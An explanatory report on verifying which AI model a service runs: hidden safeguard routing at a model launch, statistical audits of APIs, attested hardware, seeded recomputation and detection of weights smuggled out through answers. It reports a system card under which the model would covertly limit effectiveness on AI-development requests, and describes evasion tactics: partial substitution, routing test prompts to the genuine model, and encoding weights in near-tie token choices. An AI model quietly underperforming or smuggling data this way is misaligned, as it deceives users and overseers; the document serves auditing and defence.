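When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers redirected risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to launch material quoted by Constellation Research. But for requests about developing leading language models, Anthropic wrote in its system card that Fable would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user.

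After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised within days, called its decision to hide this safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible too, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand people probing it. It said that hiding the safeguard let it target a narrower set of requests and launch quickly with very few false alarms.

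Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the export controls ended, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised that users would get a notice whenever the model blocked a request and passed it to Opus 4.8. It also acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but requests about biology, chemistry or developing leading models now go to Opus 5. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. Neither model answers requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning.

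The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A lawyer who uploaded a licence agreement for a new drug could therefore trigger a switch to another model because of a technical appendix they hadn't read. In Claude's own apps, they would see a notice. The contract assistant uses Anthropic's API, where switching is off by default, so the legal-software company's program receives a reason for the stop instead of an answer. If the company sets up a fallback, it decides whether to tell the lawyer which model replied.

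### Whether to tell users at once

An immediate notice lets users act before they rely on the answer. The lawyer could check it more carefully, rephrase the question or ask a colleague. Notices also help uncover a safeguard's mistakes, because users can only report a mistaken switch if they know it happened. A researcher evaluating Fable needs the label to exclude Opus's answers, which would otherwise be mixed into the results.

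Notices also help attackers. If one rewording in 50 gets past a classifier, an attacker who sees a notice after each failure needs about 50 attempts on average and knows when to stop. Without notices, the attacker has to work out from each answer whether it came from the stronger model. That may be easy for a cyberattack, because the attacker can run the code to see if it works. It is much harder for advice on training a language model, because testing the advice might take an expensive experiment. Withholding notices therefore gives the most protection in the same cases where honest researchers would waste the most time and money on bad answers.

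A message saying that the model was switched because the user seems suicidal could feel like an accusation, or like being passed to someone else at the worst moment. This is mainly a reason to word the notice carefully. A small label with the new model's name would show users what had changed without interrupting them or commenting on their mental state.

A service can also name the model that answered without explaining exactly what triggered the switch. An attacker would still learn that a request had failed, but not which word or idea to remove. An honest user would know that another model had answered, which is usually enough to decide whether to rely on the answer.

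## Testing from outside which model is being served

A label that names the model is only as reliable as the company that attaches it. A customer who doubts the label can send the service questions and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. The comparison is difficult because most services return only text, and honest hosts can produce noticeably different text from the same weights. They choose different temperatures (how randomly the model picks each token), cut off unlikely tokens at different points, penalise repetition, or add a short system prompt. A dishonest host can also substitute another model on only some requests, or recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model.

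A test's detection rate is the share of substitutions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest services it flags. Most of the tests below have a target false-positive rate of 5%, but they meet it only if the honest service is set up the way the auditor assumes.

### Asking the model

Asking a model what it is can produce a wrong answer even when the provider is serving the model it advertises. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked a DeepSeek model about its identity through DeepSeek's own API, and it called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

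Users have also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 introduced themselves as Claude, according to Berczi and Kim's *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did so in 4 of 10 tries in the two researchers' own test. The behaviour stopped on 20 July, which suggests that Moonshot changed something on its servers. Ten tries are too few to estimate the rate well. Kimi might have learned the name from Claude's answers or from web pages about Claude. If Anthropic is right about the relaying, some Kimi users who got this answer might also have been talking to Claude itself.

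A model can pick up another model's identity from text that never mentions that model. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned open models on other models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that named a model or a lab. The fine-tuned models still often called themselves GPT or Claude. One large Qwen model, trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different version from the one it was trained on.

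A dishonest relay can dictate the model's answer through a system prompt. When Tian tested substitutes with the kind of prompt a relay might use, every one claimed to be the model the customer had ordered. Even an honest answer is usually too vague to help. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. The software company behind the contract assistant could not discover a 4-bit copy by asking the model.

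### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical comparison. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, several times each, and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

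Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two answers from the service to the same prompt, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple k that counts the positions where the two texts have the same token.

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions, two from the service agree at 14, and an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service agree at 11. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this value, the auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute the MMD, repeating this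 perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD of 4 or more, the test flags the service.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that makes a model's text traceable). Many APIs return text without dividing it into tokens, so auditors often have to compare characters, which is harder. With character comparison, the test always detected a swap to a different model family. It detected 75% of swaps from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B, but only 7% of swaps from the 8B model to an 8-bit copy of it, barely more than the false-positive rate.

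In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. With a stricter false-positive limit of 1%, they flagged 11 of the 31, including all four of Perplexity's services. One of these four differed from Meta's weights by about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo does, but the difference was mainly that its answers were less varied, which a different sampling setting could also explain. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses the connection and says the company saw none of the work before publication.

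### Small changes and mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat the tests available in early 2025 and mostly succeeded. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, such classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model from its own 8-bit copy, with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%. Benchmark scores hardly helped either. The full-precision Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

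A host can also hide a substitution by sending only some requests to the substitute. When an 8-bit copy answered 20% of requests and the genuine model answered the rest, Model Equality Testing flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag one that used only the genuine model. For smaller models, the test's detection rate stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit copy answered every request. A host that recognises well-known benchmark questions can use the genuine model only for those.

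Token probabilities are more informative than text, because even small changes to the weights alter them. But four of the 11 API providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, including AWS and Anthropic, didn't return any. The probabilities also vary a little with the chip and the software used to run the model, and a host can stop providing them at any time. The researchers concluded that no software method worked reliably for every service against a provider determined to cheat. They saw more promise in hardware that attests to the weights it has loaded.

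Later tests have improved on those that Cai and colleagues examined, especially for mixed traffic. None of them overturns the conclusion about subtle changes.

### Ranking each answer

Model Equality Testing requires repeated answers to the same prompts, and a host could notice the repetition. In the rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the auditor sends each prompt to the service only once. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, and the auditor generates 100 answers to each with a trusted copy of the model.

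The test gives every answer a score that reflects how predictable its tokens are to the claimed model. At each position, the claimed model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer full of unlikely tokens scores high. The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the m reference answers:

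r = (a + U b) / m

where a is the number of reference answers with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores above 83 of 100 reference answers, with no ties, has r = 0.83.

If the service runs the claimed model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten values should land in each tenth of the range. A different model might produce too many values near 1, because its answers contain more tokens that the claimed model finds unlikely. The auditor sorts the n values and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

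ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. The statistic adds up how far the sorted values are from an even spread, and a large total leads the auditor to flag the service.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a substitute answered from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 9 billion weights, the average was between 39% and 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for Model Equality Testing on the same number of requests. For 8-bit copies of two of these models, it was 4.9%, about the same as flagging 5% of services at random. Hidden jailbreak prompts were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%. The test also detected light fine-tuning on as few as 500 examples.

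A test can flag a trivial difference as a model substitution. One real service hosting Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Model Equality Testing compares texts position by position, so it flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, it flagged the service only 21% of the time. The rank-based test flagged the service 19% of the time even without the space.

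The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to compute the scores, so the test works only for open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues also did not try it against a host that knows the method and routes the most revealing prompts to the genuine model.

### Catching a substitute that answers one request in ten

Honest hosts run the same weights with many different settings, so a single trusted copy represents them poorly. *API-TAIL* (Mei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether any reasonable setup of the claimed model could have produced the answers. Changing a setting such as the temperature tends to shift every answer a little, while substituting another model on some requests makes only those answers look odd. API-TAIL tries to remove the general shift and then count the odd answers.

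It scores each answer by how much it would surprise the claimed model:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

The surprise sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to the token at position t. Hₜ is the expected surprise at that position if the claimed model generated the answer, σₜ² is the variance of the surprise, and the sums cover every token in the answer. A typical answer from the claimed model has a z near 0.

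These quantities all depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero. Answers that still have a z-score above 3 count as odd. To set the limit on the number of odd answers, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups that vary in temperature, penalties, precision and system prompt. For each setup, the auditor finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit.

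For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 odd answers in a batch of 200. If a substitute handles 10% of requests, it writes about 20 of the 200 answers, so the test flags the service if eight of them stand out, or fewer if some genuine answers do too. The detection rates for ordinary requests, with answers of up to 400 tokens, were:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
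|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | A smaller model in the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A cheaper model in the same family | 95% | 100% | 100% |

These are large improvements for mixed traffic. When Mei and colleagues adjusted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest setups, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions in their experiments. But the first two rows of the table show the same previous release on different hosts. It was caught most of the time on one and almost never on the other, so a dishonest provider could avoid detection through its choice of settings.

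On 26 real services that appeared to be honest, API-TAIL's false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. That rate depends on the auditor thinking of the right setups in advance. When the researchers left out setups with repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. A host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API fees and also needs a few minutes of computing on one chip.

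### Choices of tools instead of text

When an agent calls a tool, such as a calendar or a search program, many services return only the tool's name and inputs, without a written reply. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses these calls to identify the model. In a typical test, the model receives an everyday task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do it equally well. The tools are listed in random order with descriptions of similar length, so the model's choice reflects tendencies from its training.

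The researchers use 20 such tasks and repeat each 50 times, for 1,000 requests. They record how often the model picks each tool and compare the frequencies with those of a trusted reference. The comparison is again an MMD, with k equal to 1 if two answers to the same task choose the same tool and 0 otherwise, so it reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies. If the reference picks Gmail 80% of the time and Outlook 20%, and the service picks each 50% of the time, that task contributes 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 before scaling.

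The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and never flagged a model as different from itself. For closed models, an official API can serve as the reference. The test also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models.

Tool choices also change less than text when a host adds a system prompt. Wang and colleagues took five small models, kept the weights the same and changed only the system prompt. Every flag in this experiment is therefore a false positive, if the question is which model is running:

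| System prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

With only fifteen comparisons, AgentProv's rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 30%, but its advantage over the other two is clear. The text-based tests correctly detected a change in the text here, but an auditor would be wrong to report that change as a different model.

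Hosts make such changes often. A service usually reports how many tokens it received, so an auditor who sees a higher count than they sent knows that someone added text. In a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% had counts that didn't fit the model's official format. The researchers then ran all three tests on nine services. One service passed Model Equality Testing, two passed the rank-based test and seven passed AgentProv, but nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right.

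Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test. Telling a substitute which model to imitate, and showing it examples of that model's tool choices, did not help. A substitute fine-tuned to copy those choices passed on the tasks it was trained on but failed on new ones, so auditors need to keep some tasks private. Mixing the substitute's answers with the real model's worked better. GPT-5.4-mini could pass as GPT-5.4 if the real model answered 40% of requests, and GPT-4o-mini could pass as GPT-4o if the real model answered half. The researchers point out that having to run the real model this often limits a cheating host's savings, but replacing half the traffic still saves a lot. API-TAIL is much better at detecting substitution in a small share of requests, though only for open-weight models.

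### Fingerprints that spread through a conversation

All these tests compare a service with reference answers that the auditor collected in fresh conversations. In a November 2026 study, Tian examined what happens when a relay starts a longer conversation with the claimed model and then switches to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's program resends the whole conversation with each message. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of all input tokens, and a relay that switched models after turn 4 would save 52–61% of the bill.

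The switch also makes the substitute harder to recognise, because a model tends to continue in the style of the earlier answers. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and set it to flag about 5% of genuine answers. It then looked at a substitute's fifth answer, either in the substitute's own conversation or after four turns by Claude Sonnet 5.5. A third set of figures comes from a classifier that Tian retrained on conversations with a handover:

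| Substitute for Claude Sonnet | Own conversation | After the handover | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Retraining helped most with DeepSeek, whose answers were in the training data, and not at all with MiniMax, whose answers were not. An auditor would therefore need to guess the substitute in advance. The effect was weaker when the claimed model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, where detection of DeepSeek fell only from 0.98 to 0.92.

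To find the cause, Tian kept the customer's fifth message fixed and changed the earlier answers. Across ten pairs of models, a history written by the claimed model multiplied the classifier's odds that the substitute's answer came from the claimed model by nearly 700. Much of this effect disappeared when another model paraphrased the history. When a third model rewrote the history in its own style, the substitute's answers moved towards that style instead. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's answers appeared in the history, so the substitute was not simply copying. The effect was still present six turns after the handover.

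An auditor might instead interrupt the conversation with a question that different models answer differently, such as a request for a random number. Such probes caught every substitute, even after a handover. However, a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor with references from fresh conversations would have wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of them. Model Equality Testing did worse, wrongly flagging each of nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of trials.

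Probes are also easy to spot. A simple classifier recognised 98% of several common types while mistaking only 1% of real user messages for probes, so a relay could send the probes to the genuine model. Questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge are more promising. In tests with two open models, they were much harder to recognise, and they caught 97% of substitutes after a handover while wrongly flagging 3% of genuine sessions. But the auditor must first find enough questions that the claimed model answers consistently, and for one model, OLMo, Tian found only six.

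### The LINEUP test

Tian's solution is to give the reference answers the same conversation history as the answer under test. In the LINEUP test, the auditor takes a real conversation with the relay, including every answer so far, and sends it to the claimed model's official API m times. The auditor then checks whether the relay's next answer stands out from the m official ones.

A score measures how much each answer resembles the claimed model's writing. If no two scores are equal, the rank value for a turn is

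u = (a + V) / (m + 1)

where a is the number of official answers that score lower than the relay's and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay is honest and uses the same settings, its answer is just one more draw from the same model with the same history. It is then equally likely to take any place in the line-up, and u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds even if the score is a poor one, though a poor score catches fewer cheats.

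With four official answers, a relay's answer that resembles the claimed model less than all of them gets a u between 0 and 0.2. This happens by chance in one turn out of five even when the relay is honest, so a single turn proves little. LINEUP therefore combines the u values from several turns with Fisher's method, which the lineage tests on weights also use to combine results from a model's blocks. The method adds the logarithms of the u values and multiplies the sum by −2 to get X.

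Suppose the auditor checks four turns and gets a u of 0.1 each time. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.303, so X = −2 × 4 × (−2.303) = 18.4. With four turns there are 8 degrees of freedom, and an honest relay's X exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so the test flags this relay. An honest relay would produce an X of at least 18.4 about 1.8% of the time. After only one turn, X would have been 4.6, below the one-turn limit of 6.0. Four values of 0.2 would give an X of 12.9, which is also too low to flag the relay.

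Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three possible substitutes for each. After four checked turns, LINEUP detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions, close to the intended 5%. Tian fixed the hypotheses before generating the data, so the result is less likely to come from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The 16 official answers cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

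LINEUP doesn't undo the spread of style. In that analysis, it detected 82% of the substitutes, while a classifier whose threshold was based on recent honest conversations with the same settings detected 77% in the same sessions. LINEUP doesn't need such conversations, which auditors rarely have. A variant that replaces the rank with an MMD caught every substitute after four turns, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The choice of reference therefore seems to matter more than the choice of statistic.

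The official answers have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the relay's answers, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. LINEUP also misses many cases of partial substitution. In tests with open models, when the relay replaced each later turn with a probability of 25%, it detected only about 35% of cases after eight turns. A relay that knows how answers are scored can generate eight answers with the substitute and send the one that looks most genuine, which cut detection from 90% to 78%.

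The test also requires access to the official API. Many customers of unofficial resellers don't have it, so someone else would have to run the test for them. The legal-software company could run it if its clients let it send their contracts to the official API a few more times.

### What an auditor can say after a positive result

After a positive result, the software company could say, for example, that on 3 December its relay's answers to 200 contract questions differed from those of the claimed model, run with stated settings, by more than chance would explain. This would not yet show that the relay had swapped the model. Wang and colleagues likewise write that a rejection is "not proof of model substitution or provider misconduct".

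Before concluding from a difference in answers that the host is serving a different model, the auditor has to rule out harmless explanations, such as a missing space, an added system prompt, a different temperature, a long conversation or an update to the official model between the two sets of answers. Comparing token counts can reveal an added prompt, and repeating the test with new reference answers can rule out an update. The auditor can also ask the host for its settings and run the trusted copy with them. If the difference disappears, the settings probably caused it.

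A test that compares the service only with the claimed model can't identify what ran instead. The closest match on a list of candidates may also be wrong, as it probably was for the GPT-5 services that seemed to run a model with 9 billion weights. Even a confirmed substitution doesn't show that it was deliberate, since the host's servers might have been overloaded.

As with flags for distillation, the probability that a flagged relay is cheating depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 10% of relays substitute models and an auditor checks each relay once with a test as good as LINEUP. Out of 1,000 relays, the test would flag 81 of the 100 that cheat and about 50 of the 900 honest ones, so only about 62% of the flagged relays would be cheating. If the auditor repeated the test on the flagged relays and the errors were random, about 96% of those flagged twice would be cheating. But an honest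 relay that failed because of an unusual setting would probably fail again, so the auditor would still need to check the settings.

A negative result supports even weaker conclusions. If the software company's relay passes, it probably didn't replace the model outright on the requests tested. It could still be running an 8-bit copy, replacing the model on a small share of requests, or using the genuine model only when it detects a test.

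## Proving which model ran without revealing its weights

External tests are least effective against a provider that changes its model slightly or behaves well only when it detects a test. A provider that wants to be believed can supply evidence with its answers. The most direct evidence would be the weights, but a closed developer can't release them, so it needs a way to prove which weights produced an answer while keeping them secret.

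### Committing to secret weights

The provider first publishes a hash of its weights, which ties the provider to those weights without revealing them. But if the model a provider presents as its own is an unmodified open-weight model, anyone can hash the public file and see that the hashes match. The provider can prevent this by hashing the weights together with a long random number that it keeps secret. Cryptographers call the result a commitment.

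The provider can also commit to the data with a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal one piece at a time. It hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. If there are a million pieces, the provider can prove that one of them belongs to the tree by revealing that piece and about 20 hashes.

A commitment does not show that the committed model wrote any particular answer. There are three main ways to make that connection:

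| Method | What the provider supplies | What the checker needs | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | A chip's signed statement of what it loaded | The chip maker's public key and the expected hashes | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the machine |
| Recomputation and committed traces | The random seed behind the answer, or a record of the model's internal values | Usually the weights and the full input | Whoever reruns the model, and limits set by experiment |
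| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof about the answer | The commitment, the input and the answer | Cryptographic assumptions, and software without serious bugs |

### Hardware that signs what it loaded

Attested hardware works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software before running it. That software hashes the weights as it loads them.
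3. The customer's program sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing this number, the hashes and a new encryption key. The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement.
4. The customer's program checks the signature and the hashes, then encrypts its request so that only the attested machine can read it.

The protection slows a busy machine only slightly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 chip loses 2.9% of its speed when it handles 64 requests at once, and 15.4% when it handles one.

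Apple has used a design of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself, it sends the request to servers built with Apple chips. Apple records the hash of each software release for these servers in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and researchers can download and inspect the software. The phone encrypts the request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. That software is designed to delete the request after answering and gives Apple's staff no way to log in and read it.

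Apple built the system mainly to protect users' data, but a phone could identify a model in the same way, by checking a hash of its weights. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it makes the chips, runs the servers and writes the phone's checking software. A host that rents out another company's chips would find it harder to forge a statement because it doesn't have the chip maker's keys.

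Google and Meta announced similar services in 2025, and large cloud companies rent out protected machines. Attested hardware is therefore the most widely used of the three methods, though companies mostly advertise these services for privacy rather than for proving which model ran.

The main weakness of hardware attestation is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypted their memory, but the same data in the same place always had the same encrypted form, and attackers could use these patterns to recover secrets. With equipment costing under $1,000, one team recovered a key that signs attestations, which let it pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD say that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. A host that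 wants to lie about its model owns the machines, so it already has the physical access that outside hackers rarely get.

### Rerunning the model with the same random numbers

Someone who has the weights doesn't need to trust a chip, because they can rerun the model and compare the results. The model picks its words partly at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, a starting number from which software generates all the others. In one common method, the next token is

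Y = the token i with the largest value of lᵢ / T + gᵢ

where lᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number computed from the seed. If the provider reveals the seed, a rerun should give the same token at nearly every position. Small rounding differences between chips can still change the result when two tokens are almost tied.

In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues test whether the mismatches go beyond such rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that their method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Tests that use only the text often miss such copies. The rerun also takes less computing time than the original answer, because a model can process finished text about 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write it.

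TOPLOC, another 2025 method, doesn't need the seed. The provider stores the largest internal values from the model's last layer, compressed to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the model over the text once and compares the resulting values with the stored ones. But as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a match shows only that the claimed model processed the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the claimed model over it to produce a genuine record. A shared seed makes this much harder, because the cheaper model would often pick different words than the seed requires.

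The checker needs the weights and the whole input, including the system prompt. If the model is closed, only the developer, which might want to check a company that hosts its model, or an auditor with secure access can run the check. If the model is open, anyone can. Prime Intellect, the company whose researchers developed TOPLOC, used it in 2025 to check work done on outside contributors' machines while training the model INTELLECT-2.

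### Committing before the check

In SVIP, a 2024 method, the checker asks for internal values only after receiving the answer, so a provider can use the real model for the checks and a substitute for everything else. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) describes a scheme that makes the provider commit before the checker asks.

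The provider runs a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. It records the 32 strongest features for each token, builds a Merkle tree from these records and sends the root with the answer. Only then does the checker pick random positions, and the provider has to reveal the features it recorded there. The checker doesn't need the weights. It compares the features with a library of 96 reference patterns from the claimed model, using the score

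z = average of |f − μ| / σ

where f is the revealed strength of a feature, μ is its expected strength and σ is its normal variation between honest setups.

For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, Liu set the limit at 1.509, the highest score in 112 honest runs. None of those runs could exceed the limit, so they give only an upper estimate of the false-positive rate, about 2.6%. All 17 substitutes that Liu tested on three models exceeded the limits. The closest was a smaller model trained to imitate the claimed model's features, which scored 4.19. The new scheme also caught all 11 substitutes that had passed a check like SVIP's.

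Recording the features added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider processed 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it processed them one at a time. A provider can still cheat by running both models, showing the user the substitute's answer and committing to the real model's features. In Liu's setup this saved only about 3% of the running time, so a provider had little reason to do it. The saving could be much larger on a commercial service, where the real model would only have to process the answer instead of generating it. Liu tested no model with more than 9 billion weights.

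*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a commitment to all of a model's internal values. The checker picks a random path through the network, and the provider reveals the values along it so that the checker can verify that part of the arithmetic. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12. If a share σ of a computation is wrong and the checker examines k random pieces, the chance of finding at least one error is

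1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If 5% of the pieces were wrong, 60 checks would find an error about 95% of the time. A provider that altered only one crucial step, such as the choice of the final word, would probably escape detection. Each proof also exposes the weights along the path, so a closed developer would reveal a small part of its model with every check.

### Catching weights smuggled out in answers

Rerunning answers can also help protect the weights. Suppose an attacker controls a server that runs a closed model but cannot send files out. The attacker can still encode the weights in the model's answers. Wherever two words are about equally likely, choosing one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. An accomplice can then send the model ordinary questions and collect the weights bit by bit from its answers. A limit on outgoing data slows this down, but it has to be high enough to let legitimate answers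 through.

Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every prompt, answer and seed, then rerunning a random sample on an isolated server that flags tokens that would be very unlikely given the seed. An attacker can then hide data only in differences that rounding could explain. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for smuggling data. For a 1-terabyte model on a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By the same arithmetic, stealing a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take about 50 days.

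The result holds only if the attacker cannot alter the logs, take over the second server or predict which answers will be rerun. It is also unclear how many false alarms the check would cause, since the paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1% and its introduction gives 0.01%.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) examined how to combine evidence from many answers. Across four models, honest reruns disagreed with the original on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. A simple alarm based on the 2025 rule went off at the first highly suspicious token. It raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers and missed every attacker who didn't know the seed. However, the 2025 paper had not specified how to combine flags over time.

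The newer method starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often an honest server's answers do, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If 10% of answers are suspicious, as expected from an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If half of them are, the score passes the alarm level of 200 after about 11 answers. The chance that an honest server sets off the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, if the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

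In tests, this method caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed could confine themselves to near-ties. On the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, one such attacker leaked about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, a service generating 500 billion tokens a day would take about a year and a half to leak a terabyte. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 17 answers of 500 tokens each, so the check protects large files much better than small secrets.

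### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check which model produced an answer without having its weights or trusting a chip or an auditor. The provider records all the intermediate numbers in the computation and proves that they follow from the committed weights and the input. The checker tests random combinations of these numbers instead of repeating the computation, and a false computation would almost certainly fail the tests.

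A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 illustrates the idea. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

The two sides always agree if C is correct. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, an incorrect C passes the test with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion for a typical 31-bit prime. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test needs over 1,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing C. Modern systems apply related tests to the whole model while keeping the weights hidden behind a cryptographic commitment.

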